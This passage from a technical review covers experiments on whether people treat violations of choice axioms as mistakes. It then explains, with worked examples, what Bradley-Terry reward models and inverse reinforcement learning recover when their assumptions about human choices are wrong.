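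That doesn't show that people accept all their other violations. They corrected 79 percent of their violations of consistency, but there were only seven violations of the opposite rule for comparison. The evidence on independence is stronger, because Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people. In that experiment, people changed their choices in 31 percent of the 471 violations of independence and 31 percent of the 216 violations of its opposite.

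People who did well on a test of careful reasoning were also no more likely to side with the independence axiom. Those with above-average scores changed their choices to fit the axiom 27 percent of the time and dropped the axiom 30 percent of the time. For those with below-average scores, the figures were 36 percent and 17 percent. We would expect the opposite pattern if people corrected their choices because they appreciated the axiom's logic.

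Bayle and colleagues then ran an experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. People again made more corrections for the axiom than for its opposite, but the average correction rates were only 21 and 7 percent. Fifty-one percent of people adopted the opposite rule, which would give them an option they had just passed over, so many of them probably misunderstood the rules or paid little attention. The result supports the claim that people find the axiom more compelling than its opposite, but only weakly supports the claim that they regard most of their violations as mistakes.

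The evidence that people regard their violations as mistakes is strongest for two axioms, both of which are conditions for having a ranking at all. Expected utility also requires independence. These data therefore support correcting people's choices to recover a ranking more than they support correcting them to recover a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function.

### When a violation has a reason

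Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms. They tested 237 people in Bonn on stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency. They left out the opposite rules and chose lotteries that gave people a possible reason to violate an axiom, namely to avoid regret. In one choice, a random number determined which column would pay:

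| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 percent chance of €30. The first offers a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second 38 percent, so stochastic dominance requires choosing the first. But someone who chooses the first and lands in the last column gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. With the second lottery, the most she can miss out on is €21.

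If her regret is proportional to the square of the amount she missed, her expected regret is 0.18 × 9² + 0.20 × 30² ≈ 195 for the first lottery and 0.20 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² ≈ 122 for the second. If she cares enough about regret, she will take the second lottery even though it pays 36 cents less on average. When Graham Loomes and colleagues offered 90 people a version with smaller prizes in 1992, 42 percent took the dominated lottery.

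After choosing, everyone in the Bonn experiment reviewed all their choices relating to each axiom, whether or not they had adopted or violated it. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up adopting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. Of the 948 person-axiom pairs, 240 fitted one of these descriptions, and about 70 percent of those were intentional. Herweg and colleagues could classify fewer than half of the participants overall. Of those they could classify, 52 percent intentionally violated at least one axiom and made no other kind of violation. This group was about 23 percent of the whole sample.

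The label "intentional" also covers people who did nothing in the final stage. In 118 of the 167 intentional violations, people had declined the axiom at the start and declined it again at the end. They may have rejected the axiom, or they may have agreed with it but preferred to make their own choices. The other 49 cases are better evidence of deliberate violation, because people had adopted the axiom and then dropped it after seeing that their choices violated it.

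### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had first adopted the axiom. If we apply the same restriction to the Bonn data, 49 intentional violations and 71 mistakes remain, so the intentional share falls from 70 to 41 percent. That is still higher than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, where people who resolved a conflict by either dropping the axiom or changing their choices dropped the axiom about 21 percent of the time.

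The opposite rules may explain some of the remaining gap, because a sensible rule probably looks more attractive beside an absurd one. People in Bonn, who saw no absurd rules, adopted the axioms only 61 percent of the time on average. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and neither team varied only the opposite rules.

Making regret easy to see had less effect than Herweg and colleagues expected. They showed another 112 people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, without showing which prizes would occur together. Violations of stochastic dominance disappeared, perhaps because the better lottery was now obvious. For the other three axioms, 71 to 87 percent of clearly interpretable violations were still intentional. These people could not tell how much they would miss out on by choosing one lottery over another, so regret is unlikely to explain most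 of their violations.

The studies probably reached such different results on transitivity because they used different lotteries. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better than the others, so a violation was likely to be a lapse of attention. Herweg and colleagues used lotteries that earlier researchers had designed to produce cycles through regret, and they classified 73 percent of the clear violations as intentional. People may therefore regard some violations of an axiom as slips and stand by others. If so, there is no general answer to whether violations of transitivity are mistakes.

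Some axioms are also harder to understand. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, stochastic dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of lotteries, and people left more violations of these axioms unrevised. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise such violations even after an explanation. If so, people may keep their original choices without meaning to defend them, and revision rates will understate the number of mistakes. But this difficulty also makes people's initial support for these axioms less informative, since they may have adopted rules whose consequences they did not understand.

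### Is there a preference underneath?

These experiments assume that what people want can be separated from the errors they make in pursuing it. Behaviour alone can't show which choices are errors, so an analyst needs other evidence, such as what people say or do on reflection. Economists and philosophers call the attempt to remove these errors "preference purification". It aims to find what a person would choose with full information, attention and reasoning ability, and analysts usually assume that those choices would satisfy the axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck partly adopt this approach when they assume that revised choices are closer to what people want, because people then know more about the axiom and their own behaviour.

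Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that psychology does not support this picture. They describe purification as treating a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. A man in a cafeteria might take cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. He may know everything relevant about both and make no error of reasoning. The display affects which one he wants, and better reasoning wouldn't tell him which of the two desires is the real one. Correcting errors would therefore leave his choices just as dependent on the display.

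On this view, a revised choice is another choice made in a different setting, with a rule and its violation on the screen. This resembles the claim that people construct their preferences when asked. A defender of purification can reply that Savage's second answer deserves more weight than his first because he himself judged the first to be an error. That reply works where people endorse their corrections, but it doesn't show that a consistent preference underlies every violation. Many people in these experiments kept or even adopted violations on reflection.

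Defenders of the axioms sometimes deny that deliberate violations are violations. Someone who avoids regret could say that receiving nothing after turning down €30 is a worse outcome than simply receiving nothing. If the analyst describes the outcomes that way, her choice may satisfy the axioms. But if analysts can always add feelings to the outcomes, they can make any choice fit, and the axioms rule nothing out. The resulting utility function is also less useful for prediction, because her regret depends on the other option in each choice.

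In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that ranks options without assuming a hidden preference. It ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and picks A when offered all three. The rule still ranks A above B and B above C, but it does not rank C above A, because she has chosen A when C was available. The ranking can't contain a cycle if the data include a choice from the full set of options in that cycle. Every option in a cycle ranks below another, but the option she chose from the full set can't rank below any of the others. If the data included only her pairwise choices, the rule would reproduce the cycle.

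This caution may make the ranking very incomplete. For example, it does not rank the man's cake against his fruit. This is partial identification, and it can leave an analyst with no answer in the cases where people's choices conflict most.

Bernheim and Rangel allowed analysts to narrow these gaps by first discarding choices that other evidence shows to be flawed, such as choices by people who misunderstood their options. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of finding such choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people. The experiments covered aversion to small risks and the common ratio effect, Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people shift towards the riskier of two lotteries when both chances of winning are cut in the same proportion.

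In the first test, people wrote down the prizes and probabilities before choosing. Those who made no errors chose a sure payment over a gamble 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who made errors, and they also showed a larger common ratio effect. So misunderstanding the lotteries did not appear to cause either pattern. In the second test, people reported how confident they were in their choices, and the results suggested that not showing the two patterns was the error. In the third, people faced similar-looking choices that involved no risk and had one objectively better option. The same patterns appeared, which suggested that they were errors in the risky choices too.

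Bernheim and colleagues found serious problems with the second and third tests. People often reported low confidence because they feared bad luck or were nearly indifferent, not because they thought they had chosen badly. The patterns in the riskless choices became much weaker among people who understood that there was no risk. The first test was more dependable, but it missed a substantial share of the errors in the riskless choices, where the researchers knew the right answers. An analyst who uses the first test to clean a dataset will therefore keep many flawed choices. One who uses either of the other tests may discard sound choices and estimate different attitudes to risk for the same people.

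## What a fitted reward recovers when comparisons break the model

No data-cleaning method removes every choice that violates the Bradley-Terry model, but developers still fit the model. With enough data, training converges to the reward function that best fits the choices under this incorrect model. That function depends on both which pairs the developer asked about and what people chose.

### The best-fitting wrong model

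In 1982 the econometrician Halbert White worked out what happens to maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting, when no member of the assumed family generated the data. The estimate converges to the member with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution, provided that only one member attains the minimum and some technical conditions hold. If people choose A over B with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence is

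D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is zero when the prediction is exact. It grows without limit as the model's predicted probability approaches 1 for a choice that people don't always make.

White also derived the correct standard errors for this situation, which measure how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. A small standard error therefore shows that the data determine the best-fitting wrong model precisely, but it doesn't measure how wrong that model is.

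Pukdee and colleagues applied the same idea to rewards learned from comparisons. They prove that the Bradley-Terry training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

Σ w(a, b) × D(p(a, b), q(a, b)),

where the sum runs over pairs of responses to the same prompt and w(a, b) is the share of comparisons that involve the pair. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, these weights don't affect the answer in the limit, because one set of scores makes every D zero. If the model fails, a large error on a rarely compared pair costs little, and the weights can decide the ranking.

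In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues generated one dataset from Bradley-Terry scores and another from choice probabilities that no scores can reproduce, but whose best fit is the same set of scores. With about 131,000 comparisons, the learned scores came close to those scores in both cases, with typical errors of 0.10 and 0.07. However, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second. More data would not eliminate the error in the second case.

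Pukdee and colleagues suggest spotting such failures in advance by checking how the data was produced. They show that the model holds if the winning and losing responses come independently from two sources, and that any preferences that fit the model could have come from a dataset of that kind. They therefore treat it as a warning sign if each winning response is an edited version of the losing one. The sign isn't conclusive, because only comparisons that form loops can contradict the model. If annotators compare each response only with its own edited version, some set of scores will fit any choices they make, as long as they aren't unanimous about any pair.

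### One cycle, three winners

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, as would happen if three equal groups of annotators held the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The log-odds around the triple add up to about 2.1, and Bradley-Terry requires zero. The best fit depends on how the developer divides the comparisons among the three pairs:

| Share of comparisons on A-B, B-C and C-A | Highest score | Predicted A over B | Predicted B over C | Predicted C over A |
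|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Three-way tie | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | A | 59% | 59% | 32% |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | B | 32% | 59% | 59% |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | C | 59% | 32% | 59% |

The true rate is 67 percent in every cell of the last three columns. In the second row, the model predicts that people pick A over C 68 percent of the time, but they do so only 33 percent of the time.

This happens because, at the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each option equals the number it actually has. Each person's preferences are the same in both rows, but with the weights in the second row, A wins 61 percent of its comparisons, B wins 50 percent and C wins 39 percent, because the developer seldom asked about the pair that A loses.

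A large sample makes this result look more trustworthy than it is. With 10,000 comparisons, A's score would exceed C's by 0.73, with a standard error of about 0.04. Any significance test would lead the developer to conclude that A is better than C, even though people prefer C to A by two to one.

Few developers would choose such lopsided weights on purpose, but the weights depend on factors such as the topics of the prompts and the tendencies of the models that wrote the responses. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all four on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Accuracy was 82 percent for the model trained on UltraFeedback, 78 percent for one trained on Reddit votes, and 74 to 75 percent for two trained largely on questions about safety. These gaps show that the choice of comparisons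 matters at realistic scales, but they have several possible causes, since the annotators and topics differed as well as the pairs, and another reward model supplied the test labels.

### What pooling recovers

Comparisons probably violate the Bradley-Terry model mainly because they combine answers from many people. A group with varied tastes generally doesn't follow the model even if every member does.

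In this case, the best fit ranks responses in the same order as their Borda count, which measures how often voters place a candidate above its rivals. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed ranking candidates this way in the eighteenth century. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2024 that Bradley-Terry training produces this order. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, trace the link back to earlier work on voting.

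If annotators compare all pairs equally often and each response can have any score, the accounting rule implies that the fitted scores rank responses by average win rate. When A has a higher score than B, the model predicts that A beats every third response more often than B does and beats B more than half the time, so A's predicted wins exceed B's. Predicted wins equal actual wins under the accounting rule, so A also has the higher average win rate.

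This order can contradict the majority. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A-B-C and 40 percent rank them B-C-A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, but B beats C every time:

| Response | Win rate against the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

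B gets the highest score, and the fitted model predicts that B beats A 58 percent of the time, though the actual figure is 40 percent. If the developer had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have scored higher than B. There is a case for B, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40 percent of people rank A last. But a developer would be wrong to believe that the reward records what most people prefer.

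The fitted reward also doesn't measure average utility, which anonymous comparisons can't determine. Suppose 55 percent of people prefer A by 1 unit, 45 percent prefer B by 10 units, and a unit means the same for everyone. B's average utility is then 3.95 units higher than A's. But if people always pick the response they prefer, A wins 55 percent of comparisons and gets the higher fitted reward.

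The example depends on people making no errors. If each person followed the Bradley-Terry model with these utilities, those who prefer A would pick it only 73 percent of the time because their preference is weak. A would then win 40 percent of all comparisons, and the reward would favour B. Errors therefore carry some information about the strength of preferences, but only up to a point, because the probability of choosing B cannot exceed 100 percent however strong the preference. If the first group preferred A by 3 units instead of 1, A would win 52 percent of comparisons and the reward would favour A, although average utility would still favour B by 2.85 units.

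When everyone's preferences are weak, the noise curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, so average win rates closely track average utilities. The two diverge when some people have strong preferences, which is often when a mistake matters most.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, offers standards for judging a fitted reward. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's preferences form a ranking, the rewards follow that ranking. The Borda count can violate majority consistency, as in the example with the 60 percent majority. It satisfies Pareto optimality, because if everyone prefers A to B, A also beats every third option at least as often as B does.

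Real reward models can violate unanimity too, because they can't give every response its own free score. In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved this for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features of a response. Consider four responses with two features:

| Response | Detail | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 |
| Improved | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 10 | −10 |
| Very long | 40 | −15 |

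Two thirds of the annotators care only about detail and one third only about simplicity. Everyone prefers the improved response to the original. If annotators compare all six pairs equally often, the best-fitting linear reward gives detail a weight of about 0.013 and simplicity about −0.024, so the improved response scores slightly below the original.

The weight on simplicity is negative because the same two thirds of annotators prefer both long responses to the original, even though one has four times as much detail as the other. The long responses lose more similar amounts of simplicity, 10 and 15, so penalising simplicity reproduces the equal win rates better than rewarding detail does. The comparison that everyone agrees on has little influence, because its two responses are so similar that no reasonable weights would separate their scores by much.

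More flexible models don't remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, if the weights have suitable limits. These are worst-case results, with examples constructed for a model of a particular size, so they don't show how often a large reward model contradicts a unanimous preference. Large groups of annotators also rarely all agree. Unanimity is more relevant when the voters are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because one response can be better on all of them.

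### Richer representations

Another way to improve a poor fit is to give the reward model more information about each response. A language model converts the response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the reward model computes a score from the list. Two responses with the same representation must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that a richer representation helps in one respect and hurts in another. They compare the training loss with the lowest loss that any predictor of pairwise choices could achieve, and split the excess exactly:

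excess loss = representation loss + aggregation loss.

Representation loss comes from merging responses that people treat differently. The remaining loss, aggregation loss, arises because no single score can reproduce the group's preferences among the responses that the representation distinguishes.

The cycle with rates of two thirds shows how the excess loss splits into representation loss and aggregation loss. If the representation makes A, B and C look identical, the model predicts 50 percent for every pair, and the excess of 0.057 per comparison in natural-log units is all representation loss. If the representation distinguishes all three and annotators compare the pairs equally often, equal scores are still the best fit and the excess is the same, but it is all aggregation loss.

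Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess, with one term for representation loss and one for aggregation loss. As the representation becomes finer, the first term can only fall, while the minimum they can guarantee for the second can only rise, because finer distinctions expose more cycles. They tested this on human ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi (Sushi) and comparisons of chatbot responses (MT-Bench). As they added dimensions to the representation, representation loss fell and aggregation loss rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

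They conclude that the largest representation may not be the best, but this doesn't follow from the split alone. In their theory, a finer representation contains all the information in a coarser one, so a reward model can ignore the extra detail and reproduce the coarser model's scores. With unlimited data and perfect training, the lowest achievable total therefore can't rise as the representation gets finer. A minimum at an intermediate size must come from something else, such as incomplete training. In the tests of direct preference optimisation, the researchers kept the language model fixed and only averaged its implied rewards within groups, so those scores were not the best available at each size.

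The split is still useful for diagnosis. If most of the excess is aggregation loss, a larger model with a single score won't remove it. Repeated training doesn't reliably help either. Dong and colleagues simulated ten rounds of refitting the reward and then shifting the responses towards those with high rewards, and the total excess rose. Each shift changes how often each pair comes up for comparison, so the best-fitting wrong model changes too.

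### Restoring majority and unanimity

Some researchers keep the score and change how developers fit it. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. Equal coverage isn't enough without equal lengths, but a developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling. Covering all directions evenly is demanding in a representation with hundreds of dimensions, and may require collecting new comparisons.

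Even this ideal dataset doesn't guarantee majority consistency, although Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with restoring both conditions. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether developers should want majority consistency here. If 51 percent of voters favour one direction and 49 percent another, it requires the reward to follow the first group entirely, and to switch to the second if two percent of voters change their minds. Many people would prefer a compromise that shifts gradually.

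Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, enforce both conditions directly. They give each response a linear reward plus an individual correction, and use linear programming to find the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous and majority preference. If the majority's preferences contain a cycle, they drop enough majority preferences to break it but keep all the unanimous ones. The corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so a developer must score new responses with the linear part alone, which may violate both conditions. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each preference it fails to satisfy.

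They tried this on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree. In each case, five people had ranked four statements. The table shows how often the linear part of each reward reversed the group's preference:

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Second version of Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.4% | 1.7% |

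A linear reward could satisfy nearly all of these preferences, so most of the reversals under Bradley-Terry came from how the reward was fitted rather than from the limits of linear rewards. But the researchers measured the rates on the same preferences they used for fitting. With 768 features per statement, the improvement may not carry over to new statements.

A simpler repair, which Nasipuri and colleagues attribute to Xiao and colleagues (2025), reweights the training loss so that each pair counts only in favour of the majority's choice. By the accounting rule, the scores then rank responses by how many others they beat, a voting method known as Copeland's rule. This satisfies both conditions if the reward model can give every response any score. However, a majority of 51 percent counts as much as one of 99 percent, so the scores lose what information they had about the strength of preferences.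 The developer also has to know which response the majority prefers, which is hard to tell from a single judgment for each pair.

### Guarantees for a wrong model

A developer may care more about whether training puts responses in the right order than about voting principles. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) study the ranking error, the share of comparisons in which the person picked the response with the lower score. They ask whether reducing the training loss must reduce this error, without assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

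For the standard losses, a nearly minimal loss provably does not guarantee that a model ranks responses correctly. Suppose two responses are so similar that the network can barely give them different scores. A model that gives both the same score then has almost the lowest possible loss, whether or not it breaks the tie correctly. A bound that must hold for every dataset, including one made up entirely of such pairs, therefore guarantees nothing. These mistakes usually do little harm, because the confused responses are near-synonyms.

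Their remedy is to demand a margin: training penalises the model unless the preferred response leads by at least γ. With logistic loss, the guarantee is then

ranking error ≤ average loss with margin γ / log(1 + e^γ).

This bound holds however people choose, but it may be weak when they disagree. If people split two to one on a pair, the lowest ranking error is 33 percent, but with a margin of 1, the bound guarantees only an error below 89 percent, even for the best scores. The full version of the bound has separate terms for errors that more data can't remove, either because people's choices don't fit the model or because the network can't produce large enough margins. In the two-thirds cycle, for instance, any strict ranking gets at least 44 percent of comparisons wrong, compared with 33 percent for a predictor that can treat each pair separately.

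The margin also changes what the scores mean. Under Bradley-Terry, a 60 percent preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. With a margin of 1, the best-fitting gap is about 0.73, so developers can't read gaps as log-odds. Mohri and Zhong reduce the margin for similar responses to avoid creating false differences between their scores. In a test with Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, this method reached 79 percent accuracy on clearly distinct pairs, compared with 77 percent for direct preference optimisation, and 70 percent compared with 59 percent on the most ambiguous pairs. These gains are in ordering responses and don't show that the scores measure the strength of people's preferences.

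### Models without a single score

The most direct way to handle a cycle is to stop assuming transitivity. In 2025 Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed a model that gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. With two numbers per response, A, B and C can be evenly spaced points on a circle. If the log-odds between two responses are proportional to the sine of the angle from one to the other, the model reproduces the two-thirds cycle exactly. When a model fits exactly, the sampling weights don't affect the result with unlimited data, as long as annotators compare every pair.

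Such a model predicts choices but doesn't determine which response to give, since every option in a cycle loses to another. Rémi Munos and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of responses that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the two-thirds cycle, the mixture gives each response a third of the time. If A beat B 60 percent of the time, B beat C 70 percent and C beat A 80 percent, it would give A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth. Hollender and Kraiczy note that this solution matches an older voting method, Peter Fishburn's maximal lotteries. When one option beats all the others, the method picks that option every time, so it would follow the 60 percent majority that the Borda count overruled.

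Nash learning drops transitivity and no longer has a reward function, so a developer can't add up scores across prompts, set a minimum score or measure how much better one response is than another. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers by design. Dropping transitivity also doesn't recover the strength of preferences. If 55 percent of people prefer A by 1 unit, the other 45 percent prefer B by 10 units and everyone picks the response they prefer, Nash learning always selects A.

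## When the model of behaviour is wrong or unknown

Inferring rewards from behaviour takes more assumptions than fitting scores to comparisons. Besides the form of the noise, an analyst must assume how heavily the person discounts the future and what she expects her actions to lead to. The standard models are certainly wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 comparison that found detectable differences between human data and data simulated with those models. The analyst therefore needs to know how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward function becomes misleading.

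### What each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this question precise. Let f be the behavioural model that the analyst assumes, and g the process that really produces the behaviour. Both turn a reward function into a policy. If the person's reward function is R₂, an analyst with unlimited data sees the policy g(R₂) and settles on some R₁ that explains it, so f(R₁) = g(R₂). The model f is robust to g if

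f(R₁) = g(R₂) always implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

The definition also requires that assuming f leads to a reward function equivalent to the true one when f is correct, and that g never produces behaviour that is impossible under f. "Equivalent" can mean that the inferred and true reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

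| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if the goal is the best policies | Errors it tolerates if the goal is the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action has some chance and the likeliest actions are exactly the optimal ones | A wrong temperature β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight α |
| Optimal | None | None |

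The Boltzmann model is robust to so many errors about behaviour because some set of Q-values fits any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and the most likely action always gets the highest Q-value. Suppose the gardener from the earlier examples can plant her seedlings, sell them or give them away, with Q-values of 2.7, 1 and 0. She plants 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. With β equal to 1, the Boltzmann model implies that planting is better than each alternative by log 8, or about 2.1. It correctly identifies her best action but wrongly implies that she is indifferent between selling and giving away. If she could no longer plant, the inferred reward function would not show which of the remaining options she prefers.

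A wrong temperature is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. But the temperature must be the same in every state for this to hold, so the inferred ranking can be wrong when someone takes more care over some decisions than others. The optimality model assumes that the actions a person takes are exactly the optimal ones, so any departure from optimality leads it to infer the wrong best policies.

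None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even if the goal is only to recover the best policies. Suppose the gardener's discount factor is 0.9 and she plants 85 percent of the time when the alternative is to sell. An analyst who assumes 0.5 could explain this with rewards of 7.7 for planting, −10 for harvesting and 1 for selling, because planting is then worth 7.7 − 5 = 2.7. At her real discount factor, those rewards make planting worth 7.7 − 9 = −1.3, so selling would be the best policy.

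### Small errors

That analyst was far off. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct result, but their definition could not distinguish small errors from large ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they therefore measure the distance between reward functions. For each reward function, they take all those that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution, pick the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, and rescale it to length 1. The distance between two reward functions is half the distance between their rescaled versions. It is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It also limits, up to a constant factor, how much someone can lose by optimising one reward function when the other is correct.

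By this measure, an arbitrarily small error in either the discount factor or the dynamics can lead to an inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. Like Skalse and Abate's transfer theorems, these results cover all three standard models and many others.

In the gardener example, a tiny error does this only when the inferred rewards are extreme, like the earlier −180 for planting and 203 for harvesting. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, the value of planting is off by 0.01 times the inferred reward for harvesting. If the analyst limited all rewards to between −3 and 3, that value would be off by at most 0.03.

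Skalse and Abate also consider a person whose policy always stays close to the model's prediction. They prove that a model guarantees a small error in the reward function exactly when reward functions that are far apart always produce clearly different policies. No continuous model meets this condition over all reward functions, and both noisy models are continuous. If the gardener's rewards were a thousandth of their size, she would plant 50.04 percent of the time, and if their signs were also reversed, 49.96 percent. The two reward functions rank policies in opposite orders, but a tiny disturbance could turn one pattern of behaviour into the other.

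Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because large rewards can cancel out through shaping and leave the person almost indifferent. Requiring a minimum size after removing shaping and redistribution would help. In a finite environment, Boltzmann-rational people with very different reward functions of a given size would then behave at least somewhat differently. This result therefore matters mainly for people who are nearly indifferent. The requirement helps less with the results on discounting and dynamics, because it doesn't limit shaping.

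### A hyperbolic discounter

People may also discount by a different rule. According to a large body of research that Skalse and Abate cite, hyperbolic discounting describes people better than the exponential discounting in the standard models. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward r that is t seasons away at r/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Suppose a second gardener has a k of 1, and gets a reward of 2 from a young crop and 3 from a ripe one:

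| Choice | Value of young crop | Value of ripe crop | More likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young now or ripe next season | 2 | 1.5 | Young |
| Young in two seasons or ripe in three | 0.67 | 0.75 | Ripe |

An exponential discounter with these rewards would never switch, since a delay of two seasons multiplies both values by the same number.

Now suppose an analyst knows that a young crop is worth 2 to her and that her choices have Boltzmann noise with β equal to 1, but assumes exponential discounting with a factor of 0.9. Under that assumption, her choices in the first situation imply that a ripe crop is worth 1.67, and her choices in the second imply 2.34. The true value is 3. If the analyst pools the data, the estimate depends on how often she faced each choice, as it does when any wrong model is fitted. An analyst who saw only the first situation would conclude that she likes young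 crops better than ripe ones, and might arrange an early harvest two years ahead, even though she would rather wait when choosing that far ahead. If the reward function could give ripe crops a different value in each situation, the wrong model would fit perfectly, and the fit wouldn't reveal the mistake.

In 2016 Owain Evans and colleagues developed inverse reinforcement learning for people who discount approximately hyperbolically. Their method helps if people do discount this way, but Skalse and Abate leave open whether small errors in a hyperbolic model's parameters can do as much damage as errors in an exponential discount factor.

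### When better models give better rewards

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It describes the reward function by parameters θ, such as the reward for reaching a goal, and estimates θ by maximum likelihood.

Hong and colleagues first prove that if actions are continuous, then for any dataset and any assumed model, people's true behaviour could be almost identical to the model and still make the estimate of θ badly wrong. The proof constructs such behaviour by raising the model's probabilities in such narrow ranges around the recorded actions that overall behaviour hardly changes. Hong and colleagues think real behaviour is unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

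Their positive result requires strong log-concavity. For every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability must curve downwards as θ changes, at a rate of at least some positive number c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour,

where the divergence is Kullback-Leibler and the average is over the states the person visits. A better behavioural model therefore comes with a better guarantee. Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or the dynamics.

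These bounds can be very loose. If the gardener's discount factor is 0.89 and the analyst assumes 0.9, the bound on the divergence is about 11, but the actual divergence at the moment of choice is about 0.00006. The bound on θ also weakens when choices are nearly certain. If θ is the gap in value between two actions, the curvature at a choice probability of 99.9 percent is less than a hundredth of its value at 85 percent.

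The two sets of theorems use different measures of error, which is partly why they don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues use the distance between parameters because they don't know where anyone will apply the reward function, and some environment could magnify any difference. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny between reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders, as with the gardener's rewards divided by a thousand. The distance can also be huge between reward functions that differ only in scale.

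Log-concavity matters even more. If two reward functions differ by shaping, they and every mixture of them produce the same behaviour, so the likelihood is flat between them and c can't be positive. The condition therefore excludes the pairs of reward functions on which Skalse and Abate's theorems about the discount factor rely. Hong and colleagues separately assume that the data identify θ. Taken literally, their log-concavity condition fails even for the gardener, because at harvest she has only one action and its probability never changes. Hong and colleagues expect a weaker condition to be enough.

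Skalse and Abate's guarantees must hold for every reward function, while Hong and colleagues' bound concerns the average over datasets for one true θ. Skalse and Abate describe a way to bring the two approaches closer. If the true reward function probably belongs to a limited set, such as simple functions, and the algorithm always picks from that set, then robustness within the set means the inferred function is probably close to the true one. Applying this to people requires showing that their reward functions are simple in the required sense.

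Hong and colleagues tested their prediction in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They simulated players who were short-sighted, misjudged the dynamics or had not finished learning. They also recorded ten people playing and trained a policy to imitate them. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. In every case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model approached the real behaviour.

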